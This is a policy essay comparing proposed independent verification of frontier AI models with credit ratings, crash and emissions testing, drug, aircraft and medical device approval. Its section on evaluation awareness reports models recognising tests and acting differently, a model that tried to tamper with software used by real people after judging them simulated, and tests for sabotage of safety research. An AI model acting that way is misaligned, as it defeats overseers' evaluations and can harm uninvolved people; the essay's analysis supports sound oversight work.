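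Developers are the auditors' customers and may prefer an easy test to a good one, which tempts auditors to be lenient. Rating agencies faced the same temptation before the 2008 financial crisis because the issuers of securities paid them. Licensing auditors helps only if the state notices leniency and withdraws licences for it. A lenient firm can look as good as a strict one in this market. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations, concedes that the field has no accepted rules on independence and that customers can't easily tell which evaluators are competent.

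Two provisions in the bills could make leniency more attractive. Under Connecticut's pilot, a verified company can use its verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives it another reason to want a pass. The federal discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If that protection cut the cost of exposure in the Tern example from $5 million to $2 million, the softened report would be worth $2.1 million instead of $1.8 million. Even with spot checks it would be worth $1.7 million, more than the plain report. But Fathom has a serious reason for wanting clear limits on liability, because evaluators who fear unlimited claims may stay out of the field.

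### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues would have developers fund evaluations without controlling them. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, on a sliding scale. One body would license the IVOs, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. An IVO would bid for a job by submitting a plan of what it would test, how, and what information it needed. The administrator would exclude inadequate bids before comparing prices, so that a cheap but poor evaluation could not win. A developer could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or lack of skill, but could not choose its replacement.

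An IVO would be paid as it completed each stage of the work, such as delivering the evidence and the final report, whatever its verdict. It would earn nothing extra for finding more faults, since a bonus might tempt it to exaggerate. It also could not sell the developer help with fixing the faults it found. The licensing body would recheck some evaluations at random, along with those that had the highest stakes or drew credible complaints, and could order an IVO to redo poor work at the IVO's own expense.

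A developer that refused to hand over information would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could return a result of "insufficient evidence", so a developer could not pass by hiding its records. The developer and the licensing body would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the IVO had tested, the overall result and its limits. A company using the model in its own product would learn how the model performed there without seeing the developer's secrets.

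This design deals with most of the motives in the Tern example, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies it needs do not exist. Random or rotating assignment also requires several qualified IVOs for each kind of risk, and there are few evaluators now. If only two organisations can test a model's ability to help design a pathogen, each can expect about half the work whatever it finds, and removing either one for poor work would leave a monopoly.

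Others have suggested simpler funds. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool the money, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the first contributors together. This pool could start without legislation, but developers could stop paying if they disliked the results.

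A government could also do the testing itself, at least while there are few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants government examiners to start the work and accredited private verifiers to join only once the market is strong enough to resist the developers' influence. Even then, the government would make the final decision. In the EU, by contrast, notified bodies can issue or refuse certificates themselves, and in the US, aircraft makers' own staff carry out some official inspections. Government examiners would, however, need protection from political pressure and more money than CAISI has now.

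## Credit ratings and car tests: what happens when others rely on the result

Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors for about sixty years before they began charging the borrowers they rated. John Moody started the business in 1909 by grading American railroad bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. A rating sums up in a few letters how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower in default. Investors bought Moody's manuals and could have stopped buying them if the grades had been useless.

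In the early 1970s the credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging borrowers. Economists offer several explanations. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a ratings manual instead of each buying one. The collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had frightened lenders, so borrowers were more willing to pay for evidence that they were financially sound. Many borrowers also needed a rating because of the law.

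American bank regulators began using ratings in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals treated as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, wrote ratings into its rules for brokers. Brokers must hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses, and the SEC let them hold less against bonds with good ratings. To stop brokers from relying on generous ratings from unqualified firms, it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, a new category. Regulators of banks, insurers and investment funds later adopted the category too. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, the economist Lawrence White called it a barrier to entry and counted only three recognised agencies at the end of 2000: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

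### Selling a licence

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999), a law professor, argued that the rating agencies had moved from selling information to selling "regulatory licenses". A rating had become valuable because it decided how a legal rule applied to whoever held the bond, even if it told investors nothing new. The usual explanation of the agencies' success was that investors trusted their information, but the agencies prospered even as their ratings got worse at warning of trouble from the mid-1970s onwards.

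The best evidence that credit ratings do more than describe risk is the effort borrowers put into reaching a particular grade. Many funds and insurers could not buy bonds below "investment grade", which ends at BBB. In 1997 insurance companies asked Moody's and S&P to rate a number of new financing vehicles, and more than half got the lowest investment-grade rating. If ratings only described risk, there would be no reason for so many deals to land exactly at the cutoff. YPF, an Argentine oil company, got a better rating than Argentina on a $400 million issue by giving the bondholders a contract that paid out if oil fell below $14 a barrel. That contract did make the bonds safer, so the example shows how much the grade mattered, but not that the grade was wrong.

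The case of Mercury Finance, a lender, is more damaging. Federal rules barred money-market funds from putting more than 1% of their assets into a company's "second-tier" debt, and Moody's and S&P rated Mercury second tier. Two smaller agencies rated it first tier, so three funds could hold about 5% of their assets in Mercury's debt and still comply. In January 1997 Mercury failed to repay $17 million.

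Partnoy also relied on credit spreads, the extra interest that a bond pays compared with a government bond. Spreads on bonds with the same rating changed a great deal over time, which Partnoy took as strong evidence that ratings contained little valuable information. That inference is weaker because spreads also change with investors' willingness to take risk, so an agency could rank borrowers correctly while spreads at every rating rose and fell.

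The agencies' defenders point out that low-rated bonds default more often. Between 1900 and 1943, about 10% of Moody's top-rated debt defaulted, as did over 40% of debt rated Ba, just below investment grade. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, replied that anyone who followed market prices and read the news could produce ratings that correlate with defaults.

### What a grade was worth to a bank

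Basel II, an international agreement of 2004 on bank capital, spread the practice well beyond the United States. Under its standard method, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight that depended on the borrower's rating and held capital equal to 8% of the result:

$$\text{capital} = 8\% \times \text{risk weight} \times \text{amount lent}$$

For a loan of 100 million to a company, the weights gave these amounts.

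| Company's rating | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | 1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | 4 million |
| BBB+ to BB− | 100% | 8 million |
| Below BB− | 150% | 12 million |
| None | 100% | 8 million |

Suppose capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than deposits do. The 6.4 million difference in capital between an AAA and a BBB borrower then costs the bank about 510,000 a year, so it can offer the AAA company a cheaper loan even if its own staff think the two companies are equally safe. This saving is what Partnoy meant by a licence. Oddly, the last row of the table also left a very weak company better off with no rating than with a bad one.

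### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Banks applied the same logic to home loans. They pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the income in slices, with the lowest slices taking the first losses so that the top slices could get an AAA rating. The United States had not implemented Basel II before the crisis, but its bank regulators adopted similar weights for such securities in 2001. Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and in five of those years it had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500, according to the think tank Demos.

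American house prices stopped rising in 2006, and borrowers began to default. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 mortgage securities in one day. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. These downgrades changed investors' opinions and also raised the amount of capital that regulators required banks to hold. Under Basel II, a bank with 100 million in an AAA mortgage security needed 1.6 million of capital. If the rating fell to BB, the bank needed 28 million, and below BB it needed capital to cover the whole 100 million. Banks therefore had to find new capital or sell when few investors wanted to buy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them.

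The rating agencies earned money from the banks whose securities they graded, much as AI auditors earn it from developers. Partnoy told an SEC panel that the agencies' conflicts of interest and errors were only symptoms of overdependence on ratings. But borrowers had paid for ratings, and regulators had relied on them, for more than thirty years without a disaster on this scale, so neither the fees nor the regulators' reliance can be the whole explanation. Mortgage securities were different because a few banks brought the agencies a great many deals and could rearrange the slices until the top ones got AAA. The rules created the demand for that grade, and the fees gave the agencies little reason to refuse it.

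### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and substitute something "appropriate". Bank regulators went furthest. Before a bank buys a bond, it must now determine that the issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". It may look at ratings, but it must also consider and document other factors.

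For loans to companies, American regulators found no good substitute for credit ratings. Their 2013 rules give almost every company a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needs as much capital for a loan to the safest borrower as for a loan to a risky one. The rules ended the use of ratings as a regulatory licence, but they also removed a distinction between borrowers that had some basis in fact.

Dodd-Frank didn't change state or foreign laws, and the Basel agreement still lets banks in other countries use ratings. Partnoy found in 2017 that many institutions still relied on ratings mechanically even where the rules no longer mentioned them. Moody's and S&P were together worth nearly $50 billion that February, two years after S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had defrauded investors. Partnoy calls this continued reliance "stickiness". Once people have built contracts, software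 and habits around a measure, abandoning it is expensive. He offers ratings as a warning to any regulator thinking of relying on private judges.

### Stars above the legal minimum

A car must meet legal safety standards to go on sale, but it doesn't need a good star rating. The Renault Zoe, an electric hatchback, remained legal even though its rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, fell from five stars in 2013 to zero in 2021. Euro NCAP had raised its requirements, and Renault had fitted a less protective side airbag.

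The American government runs both kinds of test. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the legal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers to check. Since the 1979 models, it has also crashed cars at 35 miles per hour and published the results so that buyers could compare cars. The legal standard used 30 miles per hour, and the faster crash had about 36% more energy because crash energy grows with the square of the speed. The agency began reporting the results as stars in 1993. Five stars for a frontal crash meant that the dummy's readings implied a 10% or lower chance of serious injury.

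There is less evidence that ratings affect sales than their fame suggests. The usual example is the Rover 100, a small British car that got one star in Euro NCAP's first results in 1997. Sales fell, and Rover stopped making it within a year. But the car was a 1980 design near the end of its life, so it is unclear how much longer Rover would have made it without the test.

Carmakers' designs are better evidence. In 1997 the industry complained that Euro NCAP's test was too severe for any car to get four stars. Volvo's S40 got four that summer, and in 2001 Renault's Laguna became the first car with five. The improvement also carried over to real roads. When Swedish researchers compared cars that had crashed into each other, those with three or four stars were about 30% safer for their occupants than those with two stars or no rating.

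Carmakers also learned what the tests left out. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by car insurers, began crashing the driver-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. Four years later the institute crashed the passenger-side front corner of seven small SUVs that had its top rating in the driver-side test. Only one got the top rating again, and one got the lowest. The institute then added a passenger-side test.

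Nothing illegal had happened, and the institute could fix the problem because it was free to change its test. Insurers fund the institute, and they want accurate results because they pay for injuries. A five-star rating doesn't exempt a carmaker from the law or let anyone hold less capital or meet a lower standard, so there is less reason to design a product just to get the grade than there was with AAA.

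### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

By law, a manufacturer can't sell a car that fails its emissions tests. For decades regulators ran these tests indoors. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published timetable of speeds, and instruments collected the exhaust. This fixed procedure made results comparable between cars and laboratories, but it also made the test easy to recognise.

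Volkswagen's engineers could not make their new diesel engine meet the strict American limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, without giving up features they wanted to sell. They wrote software that checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its full emissions controls, and otherwise it cut them back. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

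Road tests, rather than laboratory tests, revealed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesels could be clean on American roads, and asked West Virginia University to check. The university's engineers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on public roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the instruments were working.

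The results came out in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. It confessed only after California's regulators retested the cars and the federal Environmental Protection Agency threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

American regulators responded by adding tests that carmakers could not predict. The European Union added a road test for new types of car from September 2017, using portable instruments on a route through towns, countryside and motorways. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Because emissions are harder to measure on the road, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times as much there, or 168 milligrams, and later cut the factor to about 1.4. The early allowance was generous,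 but ordinary new diesels had been emitting about seven times the limit on the road. Most of them had nothing as blatant as Volkswagen's software, and their makers had mostly tuned the engines to the conditions of the test.

### Models that recognise an evaluation

AI developers and governments now face a similar problem, which they call evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. One of its responses to testers was, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

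Models have since come to recognize tests more often. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by UK AISI in December 2026, found that several of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the rounds, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Considering the possibility is different from concluding that the situation is a test, or from acting on that conclusion. The figure also doesn't show whether the model considers the possibility more often in tests than in ordinary work.

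Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had already written that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

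To look for the silent kind, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI judge then scores each test conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the shares of conversations that reached 6:

| Model | Share of audit conversations |
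|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that, a regulator reading a good result cannot tell whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

Volkswagen's cars polluted less when they detected a test, but in one case OpenAI found that AI models behaved worse in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reason a good deal about how they will be judged, and these respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the gap seems to come from how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that takes the exercise for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use,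 so the scores could still help to compare models even if they misstated how often each one would misbehave.

A model can also be wrong about whether its situation is real. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is unreal. That is sensible, because otherwise a model's belief that it was being tested would excuse almost anything it did in a test.

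### Looking for a road test

The obvious remedy is to make tests resemble real use. UK AISI has built a test environment that imitates an AI company's internal systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether four models acting as research assistants would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell the environment from real use.

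That success may not last. OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Test roads don't need updating for this reason, since cars don't get better at recognizing artificial roads. OpenAI also replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and lets a new model continue them. But if the model asks for a file or runs a program, another model has to invent the response, and a small inconsistency can reveal that the conversation is simulated.

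Volkswagen's case differs from the case of AI models mainly in intent. Its engineers wrote the software to deceive regulators, and the company hid it and then lied about it. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI trained a model to recognise tests and behave better in them. Models seem to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable in general, and perhaps through training on many artificial tasks. Both companies publish what they find, and Anthropic's instructions to Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

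American and European rules ban "defeat devices" in cars, and a prosecutor can look for the engineers who designed one. An AI model's test results may be misleading without anyone having decided to cheat, so a ban on deliberate deception would miss most of the problem. A regulator could instead ask the developer to show that test results hold up in real use, whatever the cause of any difference. That would matter most where scores already have legal weight, as in the EU's Code of Practice, under which low benchmark scores can help exempt a developer from outside evaluation.

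Outsiders would also find the AI version harder to expose. The West Virginia team tested three cars on public roads with portable instruments and did not need Volkswagen's permission. Anyone can use a public AI model, but a rare failure may not show up in thousands of ordinary conversations, and the developer holds the records of everyone else's. Checking for silent awareness requires access to the model's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model can refuse. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need that access, and warns that without it governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about losing control of AI systems.

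## Medicines, aircraft and medical devices: who tests and who approves

A company can sell a car with no safety stars, but it cannot sell a new medicine, airliner or breast implant until someone with legal authority has approved it. In all three industries the company does most of the testing and pays for it, much as AI developers do. The regimes differ mainly in who reviews the results and whether that reviewer depends on the company for work.

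### Medicines

In 1937 S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The solvent, a chemical relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines.

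In June 1938, after five years of argument, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show the FDA that a drug was safe before they could sell it. But if the agency did not act within 60 days, approval was automatic.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, kept returning it as incomplete, which each time restarted the 60-day period after which approval was automatic. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The FDA then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review 4,000 medicines it had approved on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had classed about 1,050 of them as ineffective.

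The company still runs the trials. It tests a new molecule on animals first and then needs the FDA's permission to give it to people. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects. In Phases II and III, they give it to patients and look for both harm and benefit. The company then submits a large dossier, and an FDA team usually has six to ten months to decide. Because the FDA has to permit the trials, a company would find it hard to run ten and submit only the best, as developers could do with their models on Arena.

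Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the regulator's veto improves the tests. A company with more drugs in development will need the FDA's approval again, so it has a reason to behave well. AI auditors, by contrast, depend on the developer, because they hope it will hire them again.

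After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can change a drug's warnings or take the drug off the market. It also requires further studies, which companies often neglect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 such studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments.

Companies have paid the FDA to review their drugs since 1992. In the 2025 fiscal year the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, and fees of all kinds supplied about half of the agency's budget, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees that year. Together with public money, these fees paid for 5,153 full-time posts in drug review.

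A drug company pays the FDA to review its drug, but it cannot choose a different reviewer, and it pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The industry's influence comes through the conditions attached to the fees. Every five years, the FDA and the companies negotiate performance goals for the agency (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*). In the latest talks, industry representatives questioned why the agency had spent more on salaries in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*).

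BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before Americans got medicines already on sale abroad. Faster decisions may also have reduced safety. In 2008 Carpenter and two other researchers reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data.

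### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft before an American manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer and the agency agree on a list of requirements and a test for each, which the manufacturer then carries out on the ground and in the air. A modern airliner involves thousands of these checks. The FAA has never had enough engineers to make them all, and the people who know the design best work for the manufacturer. Congress therefore lets the agency delegate checks, and some Boeing employees act for the FAA in checking that the company's work meets the rules.

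In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the plane handled. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The company did not make this clear to the FAA officials who decided on pilot training, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

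An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegation programme. In a 2016 Boeing survey published by a House of Representatives committee, 39% of the delegated employees who answered had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, so more FAA engineers would not have solved everything.

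Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and a company that interferes with these employees can be fined. The FAA may not delegate checks on a critical system until it has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for retaliation against these employees, for example through their pay.

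### Medical devices

The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices. The manufacturer of a riskier device, such as a pacemaker, chooses a notified body from any member state and pays it to review the design and the factory. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can order a device off the market.

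The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP had declared medical-grade silicone but filled most of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or read the business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

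The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the old rules had not placed a general duty on notified bodies, which certify medical devices, to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might not meet requirements. A regulation passed that year requires surprise visits at least once every five years and stronger clinical evidence. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body.

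The regulation also made every notified body apply again for authorisation. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had been reauthorised, fewer than half the previous number. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk.

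| | Medicines (US) | Aircraft (US) | Riskier medical devices (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, in trials the FDA has permitted | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with checks by a notified body |
| Who pays | The company, including a fee to the FDA | The manufacturer, including the salaries of delegated staff | The manufacturer, including the notified body's fee |
| Who decides | The FDA | The FAA, relying on delegated staff for many findings | The notified body |
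| After approval | Further studies, side-effect reports, withdrawal | Compulsory repairs, grounding | Regular audits, surprise visits, withdrawal |
| Size of the regulator | 5,153 full-time posts in drug review | About 1,800 staff in this work | About 50 notified bodies, plus national authorities |

### Proposals for AI

*Certified Safe* applies the FAA's procedure to AI almost step by step. A developer would need permission before training a model above some large computing threshold, and that permission would depend partly on the developer's security. During training, the developer and the regulator would write a list of requirements and plan an experiment for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it. The proposal requires permission before training because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

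The proposal cites the safety of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, as evidence that the FAA's method works. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in a type of plane the FAA had certified.

Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful in 2024. They thought AI might not yet meet the conditions for approval regulation, mainly because regulators would struggle to enforce the rules and lacked established signs of catastrophic risk. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, starting with a 1906 law that let the government remove bad products but not veto new ones. They suggest that lighter rules, such as a duty to report incidents, could teach regulators enough to make approval workable later. They concede that this gradual approach has a serious problem, because a catastrophe might leave no opportunity to learn from it.

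*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, and found that governments do more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm is severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify. It concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, while private firms under public supervision could audit security and management and run ordinary benchmarks.

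Stein and colleagues also estimated how many staff a public body would need by scaling the number of auditing staff in each industry to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. Aviation's 1,800 became 600 to 900, medical devices' 1,200 became 100 to 200, and the 40 people who audit cybersecurity at nuclear plants became 1,250 to 2,000. These figures are only a rough guide, since the method scales 40 people up to as many as 2,000, and Stein and colleagues call them a first approximation. Even the lowest of the three results is more than twice the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit.

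The study measured who does the auditing, not how well the auditing works. It classed aviation as an industry with heavy government involvement, but the 737 MAX inquiries showed that FAA staff could formally approve a system while knowing little about it.

### From papers to bills

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model and hand over its code and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

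In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for rules modelled on the FAA. A qualified outside evaluator would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block the release. OpenAI published its own plan the same month, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not stop a launch.

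Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was less ambitious than the essay. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

The three main bills in Congress borrow from different regimes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent verification organisations. Both would resemble the European device system, except that the government would keep the veto. The SAFE AI Act would go further than the FDA, whose staff review trials that companies run. Its government evaluators would test models themselves, including those a developer uses only internally.

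Funding for AI evaluation is small compared with funding for drug review. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), which argues for compulsory vetting, put CAISI's budget at $15 million in August. A draft House bill from June would have raised this to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FDA spent $1.36 billion on drug review in 2025 from industry fees alone. The AI industry could also pay for reviews of its products. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves.

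Some opponents object to the veto itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials would use it to punish companies they dislike, and that the danger is greater for a product that generates speech. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June makes this fear reasonable, but that treatment is also a reason to have a statute written for the purpose. Amodei wants any power to block releases limited to the four risks, with safeguards against favouritism.

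### An agreed outcome to measure

Drug regulators know fairly well what to look for. Liver damage is a common danger, doctors can detect it, and statisticians can work out how much a trial shows about it. Suppose a side effect strikes a share $p$ of patients. The chance that none of $n$ patients in a trial suffers it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the FDA can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation works because future patients will resemble those in the trial.

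A test of a model's safeguards lacks this property. If 3,000 attempts to get instructions for a weapon all fail, the result supports the same estimate only if real attackers make the same kinds of attempts. Real attackers search for an attempt that works and then share it. Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, the model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

Carpenter and Ezell add that testers tend to look for harms they have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, financial regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Since their paper appeared, at least one AI risk has become easier to define. Evaluators can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and actual break-ins have confirmed the danger. There is still no comparable measure for loss of control, so a regulator could set a defensible limit for hacking well before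 it could set one for the other risks.

### A product that stays the same

A drug sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial. This was not true of the breast implants made by PIP, which mostly sold a different implant from the one the notified body had approved. The 737 MAX was a subtler case. Boeing had it certified as an amendment to the 737's original 1967 approval, and changed the flight-control software MCAS after the FAA had first looked at it.

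AI developers change their models far more often than drug makers change their medicines. Customers can also train a model further, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and each change may alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes should count as a new product. Requiring approval for every update would give the regulator more applications than it could review, but if no update needed approval, the approved version would soon differ from the one in use.

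Regulators of medical software already deal with products that change after approval. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a device maker's plan for future changes together with the device. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis. AI regulators could treat minor updates similarly, but they would need a way to tell which updates are minor. The amount of computing used for an update is a poor guide, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

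### Speed of release

According to Amodei, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. The 737 MAX took five years from application to certificate. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by December. If an AI regulator took as long as the FDA to review a model, the model would often be out of date before the decision.

Much of the delay in approving medicines comes from waiting to see what happens to patients. Evaluators can run many AI tests on computers in days, so AI approval need not take years. The European medical device rules suggest that the number of qualified assessors matters more than testing time. AI has few such assessors, though it also has only a handful of frontier developers.

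The Out of Control essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that even short approval delays can kill people. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to drugs of this type caused thousands of deaths a year. These deaths are a serious objection to slow review of medicines. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI, and the comparison is weaker if the previous model, only a few months older, stays on sale during the wait.

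### Recall after release

In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the poisonous elixir, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. An implant is harder to recall because removing it requires an operation. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women to have their PIP implants taken out.

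A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to recall than a medicine, an aircraft or a medical device, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

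The same evidence might be enough to let a company offer a model through its own service but not enough to let it publish the weights. A regulator can quickly reverse its approval of the service, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

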